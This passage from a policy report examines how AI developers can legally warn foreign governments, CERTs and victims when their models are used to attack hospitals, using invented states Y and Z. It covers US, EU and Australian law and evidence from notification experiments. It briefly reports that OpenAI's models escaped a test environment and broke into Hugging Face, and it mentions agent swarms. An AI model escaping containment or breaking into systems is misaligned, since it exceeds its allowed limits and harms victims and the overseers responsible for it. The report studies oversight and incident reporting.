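The 2015 Act, by contrast, is meant to encourage companies to share warnings about computer attacks. Its main provision, in govinfo's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" with the federal government or any "non-Federal entity", even if another law would forbid it. Indicators include the method of an attack, the weakness it used and a description of the stolen information. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

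The 2015 Act's definitions, also on govinfo, exclude any "foreign power" from the non-Federal entities. That term comes from American surveillance law and covers foreign governments and their components, so a national CERT or a health ministry falls outside the Act, and a state-run hospital probably does too. But the definition of a private entity covers any corporation or non-profit organisation and does not require it to be American. On that wording, a developer could send a private hospital in Portugal a list of the accounts an intruder took, and the Act would override the Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosing contents. The hospital could then pass the indicators to its own government, if Portuguese law allowed it.

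The 2015 Act leaves out foreign governments but does not forbid companies to warn them. It expressly does not limit "otherwise lawful activity". A company that warns a foreign CERT gets no protection from the Act and must make sure that other laws allow what it sends.

Even this limited protection may not last. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, 2025), and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). A further stopgap keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The obstacle is in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who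 chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

### Agreements that answer requests

Governments have built faster ways to get evidence from companies abroad, but all of them start with a request. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the United States can make an agreement that lets another government send its orders directly to American providers. The United Kingdom's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Without such an agreement, a foreign government that wants the contents of a conversation normally has to ask the US government for help and an American court has to approve, which can take months.

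The statute on govinfo sets demanding conditions. The US attorney general must certify that the other country's law robustly protects privacy and civil liberties. Each order must concern serious crime, name a specific person, account or other identifier, and be reviewable by a court or another independent authority. The foreign government may not intentionally target Americans or anyone in the United States, or use an order to infringe freedom of speech.

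The Stored Communications Act's exception for CLOUD Act agreements applies only when there is an order, so a developer can't use it to volunteer a conversation. But a developer can tell Australia that someone used an account to attack a hospital there, and the Australian police can then order the developer to hand over the conversations. The police need some way to identify the account. A case number in the developer's notice might be enough, since the statute accepts any "specific identifier". If so, the notice could leave out the user's name.

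The EU's e-Evidence Regulation of 2023, set to apply from 18 August 2026, works similarly inside the EU. A judicial authority in one member state can order a provider's representative in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. It can also order the provider to preserve data while a fuller request follows. The regulation does not require providers to volunteer information. An order for the contents of communications held by an American provider may conflict with the Stored Communications Act unless an agreement with the United States covers it.

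An affected state therefore has to learn of the event before it can request conversations. If a hospital hasn't noticed a break-in, it can't tell the police which company to ask, so these agreements don't replace a duty to notify.

### European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to American developers when they serve people in the EU. It protects personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A hospital's name, the date of an attack and the weakness the attacker used are not normally personal data, so the GDPR rarely prevents a developer from giving a basic warning. A user's name is always personal data, and an IP address can be.

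A developer sending personal data to a government outside the EU must satisfy two sets of rules. It first needs a legal basis for disclosing the data to anyone. The GDPR's preamble helps by recognising the reporting of possible crimes and threats to public security to the competent authority as a legitimate interest. But a notice that names someone as a suspect may also come under Article 10, which restricts the handling of data about criminal offences.

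The second set of rules governs transfers to countries outside the EU. The European Commission has declared some countries' data protection adequate, but these decisions don't always cover the police. Canada's, for example, covers only businesses subject to its private-sector privacy law. Without such a decision or suitable safeguards, the developer needs an exception under Article 49. One allows transfers for "important reasons of public interest", but EU or member-state law must recognise that interest. Another allows transfers that protect someone's life, but only if the person whose data is being transferred is incapable of consenting, a condition that is hard to meet when that person is the attacker.

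If Australian law requires a developer to name a user in the EU, that requirement does not itself count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, because Article 6 recognises only obligations in EU or member-state law. The developer would have to find another legal basis for sharing the name or leave it out of the notice. The EU could solve the problem by stating in its own law that warning an affected state of a serious AI incident is an important public interest, and by limiting which personal data a company may send for that purpose.

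### Export control and secrecy

Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has controlled exports of some hacking tools and the technology behind them. The controls on technology make an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, provided the information goes to those responsible for making or coordinating the repair. A developer can therefore tell a foreign CERT how an attacker got into a hospital's system. Sending the attack program is riskier because it may need a licence, depending on the country and whether the recipient is a government. A CERT can usually repair the weakness without the program.

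Weapons raise a similar problem. If a user has extracted from a model instructions for making a nerve agent, a notice that reproduced them could breach export rules and would spread them further. The affected state needs to know that the user sought the instructions, how far the user got and where the user may be.

Secrecy rules matter when the developer's information came from the government. If an intelligence agency told the company in confidence who was behind an account, the company can't repeat that to another country, and the 2015 Act also requires that sharing protect classified information. *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act* (Kris, 2026) explains that courts can also order a provider not to tell a customer that investigators have obtained the customer's data. Such an order keeps the warrant secret, but not an attack the developer found in its own logs, so the developer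 can warn the hospital without mentioning the warrant. If even a warning might alert the suspect, the developer can ask the court to clarify the order.

### Protecting those who report

Even where the law allows a notice, a company may worry that someone will later use it against the company. Reporting protections limit this risk. Mayer Brown lists four in the 2015 Act: protection from liability, exemption from release under freedom-of-information law, an antitrust exemption, and limits on how regulators may use what companies share. For example, state and local governments may not use an indicator to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activity, although they may use it to inform new rules on protecting information systems.

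Australia's version is called "limited use". Under 2024 legislation, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency and its National Cyber Security Coordinator may use what a company tells them about a cyber incident to respond to it and to help protect others. They may not pass it to a regulator to build a civil case against the company. A regulator can still obtain the same facts with its own powers, and the protection does not cover crimes.

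The review that followed the Medicare breach recommended that the government explore similar protections for disclosures by AI developers and others. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes this fourth recommendation, which describes the protections as "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". They would cover near misses as well as incidents, including some that a rule written for cyber incidents would not cover, such as a swarm of agents filling an abandoned wiki with posts.

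Critics of the AI companies may think it too lenient to stop prosecutors from using a company's own account against it. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of the companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. He was talking about penalties in general, but this protection would make such prosecutions harder. A company might also report early and in great detail to protect as much evidence as possible.

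A duty to report also weakens the case for protection, since a company that must report does not need a reward for doing so. Protection can still help, because a mandatory report can be short and evasive and near misses may fall below the threshold, and a protected company has less reason to withhold this information. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, such as a confidential one for learning, like those in US aviation, and another through which the public can report harm and prompt an audit. Australia could protect the text of a notice and still let a regulator investigate the event and punish a company that reported late or left out what it knew. Protection should also end if the company knowingly misled the recipient.

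Each of these protections works only in the country that enacted it. Australia can stop its own agencies from misusing a notice, but it can't stop a court in San Francisco, where British Columbia is already suing OpenAI, from ordering the developer to hand over its copy. Likewise, the American exemption from freedom-of-information law doesn't cover a journalist's request in Ottawa. Only the developer's home country can protect notices in its own courts, and the 2015 Act does not do so for notices to foreign governments.

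### What may go out without an order

The table shows what a developer may disclose voluntarily, without a warrant or foreign order. It is based mainly on US law and on the assumption that the Stored Communications Act covers the service.

| Information | To a private hospital abroad | To a foreign government | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical indicators: attacking servers, the weakness used, traces to look for | Yes, with the 2015 Act's protection while it lasts | Generally yes, without that protection | Export control on attack programs; EU law if an IP address identifies a person |
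| General description: which hospital, when, how serious | Yes | Yes, if it does not reveal what the user wrote | The broad definition of "contents" |
| Account identity: name, payment details, IP address | Yes under US law, but a hospital seldom needs it | Probably yes | Doubt about the Act's wording; EU rules on transfers |
| Conversation content: prompts and answers | No, except with consent, or for threat indicators under the 2015 Act | No, except with consent; in an emergency it may go to US authorities | The Stored Communications Act |

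The second row is less certain than it looks, because a developer usually learns about an attack by reading what the user and the model wrote. The developer can reduce the risk by describing effects on the victim's systems, such as a login to a hospital's booking system at 02:14 with a valid password. The hospital's server may have recorded that login too, and describing it reveals little of the conversation.

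### The eleven hospitals and the law

In the invented hospital case, the developer can tell Y's CERT which hospitals the intruder attacked, when and how, without waiting for an order.

The patients' logins are harder to share, because they are in the intruder's session with the model. The 2015 Act probably lets the developer send a private hospital the list of that hospital's affected accounts. For a state-run hospital, the developer could rely on the Stored Communications Act, which allows disclosure with the consent of either the sender or the recipient of a message. The hospital was arguably the recipient of the model's requests to its booking system and the sender of the data its server returned. The developer could phone the hospital, ask for written consent and then send the list. No court has tested this argument for an AI agent's traffic. If the lawyers are still unsure, the hospital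 can reset every patient's password without seeing the list.

In Z, the law lets the developer send more than it should. Read literally, the Stored Communications Act would let it give the account holder's name to police who misuse personal data. If the account holder is in the EU, the GDPR also gives the developer a legal reason to refuse.

The warning to the three hospitals in Z is lawful whether or not the state owns them. If the intruder begins cancelling urgent operations in either country, the emergency exception lets the developer send the conversations to the FBI the same hour. If Y has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, its police can use the case number in the notice to order the developer to hand over the conversations, provided the account holder is neither American nor in the United States. Z's police would have to ask the US government for help.

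## Sending the notice through computer emergency response teams

When the law allows a developer to give notice of a break-in, the usual recipient is a national computer emergency response team (CERT). CERTs have passed warnings across borders for more than 30 years, but studies of how often these warnings lead to repairs have had disappointing results, so a developer should also contact the victims.

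### How the teams came about

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It slowed or halted thousands of computers, by a common estimate about a tenth of those online. Administrators at several universities took the program apart and wrote fixes, but many had disconnected their machines from the network they normally used to talk to each other, so they duplicated work and the fixes spread slowly. Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which became the first computer emergency response team (CERT).

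Other American agencies soon had teams too. When a worm got into NASA's network in October 1989, the teams found it hard to work together, and in 1990 several of them founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. It now has hundreds of member teams in more than 100 countries, so a team in Warsaw can look up its counterpart in Nairobi. National teams spread through Europe and Asia during the 1990s. Many call themselves CSIRTs, partly because Carnegie Mellon owns the trademark "CERT".

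Most national teams can't order a hospital to do anything. They depend on people wanting their help and trusting them to keep a confidence.

### How a case crosses a border

Suppose a researcher in Canada finds signs that an intruder controls a server in Austria. She can report it to Canada's national team, which will forward the report to its Austrian counterpart, CERT.at, or she can write to CERT.at directly. CERT.at staff log the report, then decide whether it is genuine, how urgent it is and whether they are responsible for it. CERT.at handles every .at domain and every server that location data place in Austria, according to its *Emails From Us*. Many of the reports arrive in bulk, so CERT.at removes duplicates and puts the data into a single format before passing anything on.

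Next, someone has to find the server's owner. CERT.at (2024) describes looking up the server's IP address in the RIPE database, which records who holds each block of addresses in Europe. This works well for organisations that run their own network and read their mail. Often, though, the database gives only a general contact address at an internet provider or hosting company, and the warning reaches the owner, such as a hospital that rents its booking system, only if the provider's staff pass it on.

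If the cause is a flaw in a product, the team also contacts the manufacturer and agrees on a date for telling the public. The date gives the manufacturer time to write a fix but limits how long it can take. The American team for industrial control systems, now part of CISA, could make a flaw public 45 days after first contact if the manufacturer did not respond or would not set a reasonable timetable, even if no fix existed. Chemical Facility Security News (2016) quotes the policy.

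A deadline of this kind makes no sense for an ongoing break-in, because the intruder already has the password and the victim can change it today. The team warns the victim immediately and decides later whether to publish anything.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

People pass on a warning more readily if they can control who else sees it. The Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains, lets them label each message to show how widely it may be shared. The current version dates from 2022.

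| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the organisation and among its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share a message more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender. A cautious lawyer might choose red for a notice about hospital break-ins, but then the duty officer who opened it could not warn the hospitals without permission. Amber is usually the right label for a notice to a national team, because it lets the team share the notice with its clients, and the protocol counts the organisations the team serves as clients.

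Traffic Light Protocol labels depend on trust and have no legal force of their own. A court can order a team to hand over a message marked amber, and a police force that wants a list of patients is unlikely to follow the label's limits on sharing.

### Forwarding inside the European Union

EU law requires some of the cross-border sharing that computer emergency response teams otherwise do by custom. The *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) requires hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations to report significant incidents in stages, starting with an early warning within a day. If an incident concerns two or more member states, Article 23(6) requires the national team or authority that received the report to inform the other affected states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, where appropriate and without undue delay. The AI laws in force do not require authorities to pass on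 incident reports in this way.

NCSC-NL, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, pointed out in a discussion paper that member states could exchange these notifications only by hand, through their network of CSIRTs. It proposed a shared system like the one European police forces use to check each other's alerts. The teams have no duty to forward notifications outside the EU. Article 10 of the NIS 2 Directive says only that they "may cooperate" with national teams elsewhere.

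The duty to report falls on the victim, which may not have noticed the break-in. A developer that sees the break-in in its logs has no duty under the directive to report another organisation's incident, but it may do so voluntarily. Article 30 lets organisations outside the directive's scope report significant incidents, threats and near misses without taking on extra obligations.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, has a stronger forwarding rule. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents that affect their products' security and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that this duty applies more than a year before the rest of the Act's technical rules. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the online tool for these reports. The tool was not live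 on 29 June 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026).

The team that first receives a report must share it without delay with the teams of every member state where the product is available. The European Commission explains that a team may hold a report back in exceptional circumstances, for justified cybersecurity reasons. A separate act of December 2025 sets out those reasons.

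The Act probably wouldn't oblige a developer to report the hospital attacks, because a customer who uses a working model to attack a hospital is not exploiting a flaw in the model. Its forwarding rule is still worth copying, but a legislator could change the recipients from the countries where the product is sold to the countries where the developer has found victims.

### Routine warnings in large numbers

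Some warnings already cross borders every day, such as the early ransomware alerts that CISA began sending in late 2022. Criminals who break into a network often take hours or days to lock the victim's files, so an early warning gives the victim time to remove the intruders. Romans explains in *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic* that the tips come from security researchers, infrastructure providers and threat-intelligence companies. CISA's field staff then contact American victims, and CERTs abroad help reach victims in other countries.

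CISA sent more than 1,200 of these alerts in 2023 and shared 294 with 27 partner countries, according to its *2023 Year In Review*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the total had reached 4,300 by August 2025, including warnings to at least 60 foreign governments. CISA estimates that the alerts have prevented more than $9 billion in damage, though nobody can observe what the attackers would have done otherwise. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, credits much of the programme's success to CISA's ability to alert a potential victim in less than an hour.

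One man, David Stern, sent all the notices. He resigned in December 2025 after the Department of Homeland Security told him to move to another agency or leave. CISA said the programme continued, but people familiar with it told Cybersecurity Dive that it had relied on researchers who trusted Stern personally. In October 2026 the agency was still recovering from large staff cuts, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026).

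The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit founded in 2004, says it scans 3.7 billion internet addresses a day for weaknesses and signs of infection, and sends free daily reports to 201 national response teams covering 175 countries and territories. Each network's data go only to its owner and the relevant national team. Outside investigators can also use these channels to send their own notices to victims (Shadowserver, 2022). A developer with a list of compromised servers in 40 countries could ask to do the same.

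### What the experiments found

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read a server's memory. Three weeks later, researchers scanning the internet still found hundreds of thousands of vulnerable machines. They excluded devices that owners probably couldn't repair and identified 4,648 contacts for the rest, mostly the addresses networks list for abuse reports.

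They then split the contacts at random, emailing half on 28 April and the other half on 7 May. Within a day, 20.6% of the first group had repaired at least one machine, compared with 10.8% of those still waiting for an email. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The second group caught up after receiving its emails, and both reached about 57%. More than three quarters of the contacts in the first group never replied, yet 59% of these had repaired something within three weeks.

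*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested who should receive warnings about three security problems: industrial control systems exposed to the internet, faulty firewall settings, and servers that criminals could use to flood others with traffic. The researchers assigned contacts at random. They warned some operators directly. For others, they wrote to the national CERT, or asked US-CERT, then the American national team, to pass the warnings on to the right countries. A control group got no warning, except in the firewall test, where the researchers compared the results with repair rates from before anyone had been warned.

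| Who received the warning | Firewall faults: contacts that repaired something within two days | Industrial systems: the same |
|---|---|---|
| Operator directly, with a detailed message | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| National CERT of the operator's country | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| US-CERT, asked to pass it on | 1.4% | 1.0% |

Direct, detailed messages did significantly better than either CERT route. After two weeks, the repair rate among operators who received them was 2.4 times the comparison rate for firewalls and three times for industrial systems. Notices sent through US-CERT did no better than sending nothing, and one national CERT told the researchers that it had received nothing from US-CERT. Some national teams clearly warned their operators, while others seem to have ignored the message. Translating the message did not help in the four countries where the researchers tried it, and neither did repeating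 it.

Even the best treatment led at most 18% of contacts to repair anything, and no treatment worked for the traffic-flooding servers. Many countries had no CERT to write to, and many of these were in Africa or Central America or were small island states. Between 8% and 19% of the affected machines, depending on the flaw, were in countries without a CERT.

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, had even more trouble reaching anyone. They sent 35,832 reports about a list of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites, but only 2,064 (5.8%) got through. When a site's owner read the report, the site was repaired about 40% of the time. A month later, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable, and the warnings had worked only slightly better than no warning.

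The hosting companies in between may be part of the problem. Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier researchers mostly studied what the sender controls, such as wording and channel. They instead examined how hosting companies process the notices they get.

These experiments mostly concerned weaknesses that had not necessarily been exploited. An operator may put off repairing a firewall for months but is more likely to act on news that an intruder is already inside. Google's records of 760,935 website hijackings in 2014 and 2015 support this. When Google could write directly to a site's registered owner, more than 75% of sites recovered, compared with 43% when it only put a warning in search results. Owners who had registered with Google may already have been more careful, so direct contact may explain only part of the gap. More than 12% of the sites that recovered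 were hijacked again within 30 days, often because the owner had removed the symptoms without fixing the cause.

### Warnings that disappear on the way

A recent Dutch study helps explain why notices sent through CERTs can fail to arrive without anyone noticing. Dutch municipalities have their own CERT, which relies on the national one for Shadowserver's data. *Tell Them They Are a Responsible Entity, Not a Customer* (Ethembabaoglu, Kadenko and colleagues, 2026) compared that data with the municipal team's records. For the six types of report that the national team forwarded at all, Shadowserver found a problem at a municipality on 1,365 days between 2018 and 2024. Only 378 of those days, about 27%, led to a notice, and there were no notices in 2019.

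The national team had deliberately left out some types of report to avoid overwhelming the recipients, but a practitioner at the municipal team did not know this. Staff could only guess why other reports had not arrived. Some emails may have failed, the software had sometimes been offline, and someone may have unticked the municipal team's address for a time. The municipal team could not notice that a warning was missing if it didn't know the warning existed, and the national team did not routinely check whether its warnings arrived. The national team's staff had wanted such checks, but they lacked the resources and had more pressing priorities, so the fault went unnoticed for years.

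A developer that sends a notice to a CERT and hears nothing should not assume that someone is dealing with it. It should ask the CERT to confirm which victims it has reached.

### OpenAI's policy on other people's software

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies the CERT tradition to flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, whether through AI-driven code review, human research or ordinary use. A security engineer reviews each finding, including automated ones, before OpenAI reports it privately to the software's manufacturer or volunteer maintainers.

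OpenAI may also share a flaw with CERTs, CISA and similar bodies inside and outside the United States, even without the manufacturer's agreement. It sets no date for publication, but may publish if attackers are already using the flaw, if the manufacturer does not respond or is unlikely to act, or if publication is essential to protect people. OpenAI can depart from the policy whenever it chooses, and the policy gives no one a right to be notified.

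This flexibility helps a manufacturer with a good reason for delay, but people running the faulty software have no date by which they can count on being told about the fault. The 45-day policy for industrial systems gave them such a date, at least when the manufacturer was uncooperative.

The policy doesn't cover misuse intelligence or harm by OpenAI's own agents. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, the policy would have covered the flaw if it was in someone else's software, but not the break-in. A developer could fill this gap by committing to tell the national CERT of any country where its models or users have broken into a system. It already has staff who write to CERTs and a mailing list for managing the correspondence.

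### What carries over to AI misuse

Most of the CERT system suits AI developers well for reporting computer break-ins. The teams know how to read a list of attacking servers, and they can contact a hospital's technical staff in their own language.

People who find a flaw in software customarily tell the manufacturer first, because only the manufacturer can fix it. This custom does not suit misuse. If a customer uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer can close the account, but the hospital has to change its passwords, so it needs to be told immediately.

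Deadlines are also harder to impose when the developer's own agent does the damage. In software security, an outsider who finds a flaw can publish it if the manufacturer stalls. After an agent escapes, the developer may be the only one that knows. A CERT can't start a 45-day countdown on an event it hasn't heard of, so the deadline has to come from a law that applies to the developer.

CERTs are also the wrong recipients for warnings about many kinds of harm. A duty officer who learns that a user is planning a school shooting can only call the police, which the developer could have done sooner itself. CERTs are also poorly equipped to judge whether someone's questions about a virus amount to a weapons programme. That warning should go to the public health contact point that states maintain under the International Health Regulations and, if a crime seems likely, to the police. Fraud that reaches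 people through a chatbot rarely involves breaking into a computer, so a CERT may have nothing to repair.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts the software disclosure process to AI with this variety in mind. It proposes reporting dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design a pathogen, before anyone misuses them. A coordinator in the US government would pass each report to agencies with the expertise to respond, and each type of risk would have a lead agency. O'Brien and colleagues argue that responsibility for particular dangers is often unclear now, especially for new ones such as models that act autonomously or deceive people. The proposal is about American agencies, but foreign states face the same difficulty, and a developer can't solve it by sending everything to the CERT.

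National teams' capacity to handle notices is uneven even for break-ins. Shadowserver supplies reports to 201 national teams from 135 countries, according to its 2025 conference slides, and some teams cover territories beyond their own. A few years earlier, it supplied 132 teams covering 173 countries and territories. It has since added 69 teams but only two countries or territories. Shadowserver says it has used British funding to seek out teams in Africa and the Indo-Pacific, and that it offers training to help countries use its reports. A team with a mailbox and two staff may still need a telephone call to notice one urgent message among hundreds.

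Legislators have reason not to let a developer meet its duty just by emailing the national CERT, because direct warnings worked better in the experiments. A CERT can still follow up with operators who do nothing, so a rule could require the developer to notify both the victim and the CERT whenever it can identify the victim, and only the CERT when it knows just a server's address.

### Routes for states Y and Z

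In the invented case, an intruder has used the developer's model to break into eight hospitals in Y and three in Z. Y has a staffed CERT, so the developer should ring its duty desk and send the notice while still on the line. The developer should mark the notice amber so that the CERT can warn the eight hospitals and describe the attack to other hospitals in Y that use the same booking system.

The developer should contact the eight hospitals itself on the same day, without waiting for the CERT. Each hospital's list of affected accounts can carry the stricter amber label, with a sentence allowing the hospital to share it with whoever runs its booking system. Without that sentence, a hospital that rents its software might hesitate to send the list to the only people able to lock the accounts. The developer can tell the CERT which hospitals have replied so that the CERT can follow up with the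 rest.

If the intruder also used a previously unknown flaw in the booking software, the developer should send the software's manufacturer a separate notice with the technical details and a date for publication, because hospitals in countries the intruder didn't attack may run the same program. The eight hospitals shouldn't have to wait until that date to learn that someone has their passwords, or to get any temporary protection that doesn't reveal the flaw to others.

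Z has no CERT, so the developer has to find the three hospitals' technical staff itself. Email is a poor choice because so few of Stock and colleagues' reports got through and because the intruder may be reading the hospitals' mail. The developer should telephone the hospitals on numbers from a public source, have someone who speaks the language make the calls, and give them a way to check that the call is genuine.

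The company that hosts the booking system can sometimes block the intruder faster than the hospital can, but the developer should first find out who owns that company. If the state telephone company does, the police may be able to read whatever the host receives. The developer should make the same check before using Shadowserver's channels, because the hospital's network may be registered to the state telephone company. A CERT in a neighbouring country might know a trustworthy engineer in Z, and the developer can ask for an introduction without naming the hospitals.

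The health ministry should still receive its shorter notice, without names. If a hospital doesn't answer, the developer should try another person or another channel, since Li and colleagues found that resending the same message had no effect.

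## Sending the notice through the home government or a clearing house

A developer that can't find the right person to contact abroad could tell its own government or a clearing house at home, which would pass the warning on. No clearing house for AI misuse exists yet. The nearest working model is the CyberTipline, through which American technology companies report suspected child sexual abuse to police around the world.

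### Telling the home government first

A company in San Francisco can set up one contact in Washington and practise using it before anything goes wrong. The US government has embassies in most countries, officers who already work with foreign police, and secure links to foreign intelligence services. It may know that Z's police persecute critics, or that the group behind an account attacked someone else last year. It also has experience with unsavoury partners, and the Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* notes that Congress has worried about the poor human rights records of certain foreign agencies. If officials send a warning to the wrong ministry, legislators can call them in to explain, which is harder to do with a company's security staff.

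The law favours this route too, since the emergency exception for users' conversations covers only American authorities.

American agencies have a mixed record of passing on cybersecurity warnings. CISA's ransomware alerts reached dozens of governments, but the notices that researchers sent through US-CERT had no more effect than sending no notice.

A relay also adds delay. Officials have to decide whose case it is, check the facts and clear the wording, and if an intelligence agency contributes anything, the whole message may become classified. There is further delay inside the receiving government, even when the notice is sent directly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that the Australian prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal. An American official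 might well have phoned Australia's signals intelligence agency instead of writing to a public inbox, so in this case a relay could have been quicker.

Politics is a more serious problem than delay. A government may favour some recipients over others or keep the information for its own use. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years and used a tool that exploited it for spying. The tool was stolen, and in May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used it to lock computers around the world, including in English hospitals. Sometimes the home government is itself the attacker. If a developer's logs showed an American agency using its model to break into a foreign ministry, a rule to tell Washington first would alert the attacker before the victim.

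An American legislator should also consider what would happen if other countries adopted the same rule. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and has barred people from giving unpublished details to most foreigners. If every home government had first claim on a notice, the Chinese government would decide whether the Philippine government heard about harm done with a Chinese model.

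A foreign state cannot assume that the home government knows about an incident. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, although OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Mehta (2026) argues in *Out of Bounds* that the breach exposed deep flaws in AI oversight. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed a White House accord committing them to controls and audits, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves".

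These objections are strong enough to rule out a law that requires developers to get their home government's permission before warning anyone, but they are much weaker against a law that requires developers to send that government a copy of the notice. The government could still ask a developer to delay a notice, in writing and with an end date, and its embassies could follow up where the developer had failed to reach anyone.

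### The intelligence agencies' duty to warn

American intelligence agencies already have a written duty to pass some warnings to foreigners. ODNI's *Duty to Warn*, a directive the director of national intelligence signed in July 2015, applies when an agency acquires credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The agency must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim. The victim need not be American, and the threat can also be against a building or a business. In principle the obligation is decades older, according to FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015).

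A senior officer first confirms that the information is specific enough for a useful warning. A different officer decides whether to waive the duty, for instance because the victim already knows, is a terrorist, or could not be warned without unduly endangering sources. If none of the listed reasons applies, the agency resolves doubts in favour of warning. Staff write an unclassified version, called a tear line, that omits how the agency learned of the threat, and they can deliver it anonymously if that is the only way to protect sources or staff. When a threat is too close for consultation, an agency can warn first and tell the FBI or CIA within five days. It must record each decision not to warn.

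Two cases from 2024 show such warnings reaching governments hostile to the United States. American officials said they had privately warned Iran before the Kerman bombings of 3 January, which killed more than 80 people. In early March the United States told Russia of a planned attack on a large gathering in Moscow, and the White House later cited the duty to warn. President Putin dismissed Western warnings as blackmail three days before gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall. So a government can relay a warning to a hostile state, at least when lives are at stake, but the recipient may not believe it.

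The agencies don't publish how many warnings they give, so nobody outside can tell how often they waive the duty. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, a lawsuit sought records of whether the agencies had warned him. Four agencies, including the CIA and FBI, refused to confirm or deny that any such records existed, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*. Outsiders would especially want to check in a case like this, because Saudi Arabia is an American partner. The directive gives victims no right to sue, but Congress still relies on it. The U.S. Code's *Title 50, §3374* builds on the directive's procedures for threats to Americans inside the United States.

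The directive does not cover computer break-ins. In Defense One (2022), a RAND researcher suggested extending the duty to cyberattacks, theft of intellectual property and disinformation. Without that change, the directive would require the agencies to warn the eleven hospitals only if the intruder threatened patients' lives.

The directive could already help a developer with threats of violence. The FBI's intelligence staff are part of the intelligence community, so a report to them about a user planning a shooting in another country could trigger the duty to warn. Such a report might not have changed the outcome at Tumbler Ridge, because the directive covers credible, specific and impending threats, and OpenAI had decided that the user's messages showed no credible and imminent planning. But the FBI would have given a second opinion under a rule that favours warning.

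### What AI safety institutes share

Several governments have specialist bodies that test AI models, and these bodies belong to a network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed three tiers for what the British and American institutes should share with the others. The tiers are based on how much a leak of the information would expose a company's secrets, or help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones.

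| Tier | Default | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share | Standards for testing and managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Early safety research; test results after a model's release; risk forecasts |
| "High Trust" | Don't share with the network, though perhaps with chosen allies | Companies' reports of cyber incidents; test results before release; model weights |

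Thurnherr puts cyber incident reports in the most restricted tier because a detailed report could reveal a developer's weak points and help someone steal a model. Companies might also stop confiding in an institute that passed on their secrets. She accepts that less detailed reports could go to the network. She is concerned with attacks on developers, and a notice that someone used a model to break into a hospital reveals little about the developer's own defences. Such notices should not face the same restriction just because they are also called cyber incident reports.

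The network has since moved away from incidents. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, on how outside evaluators should test models (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Their staff know each other and could call a counterpart about a break-in, but the network's published work is about testing. The network has one African member and none from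 Latin America.

### How the CyberTipline works

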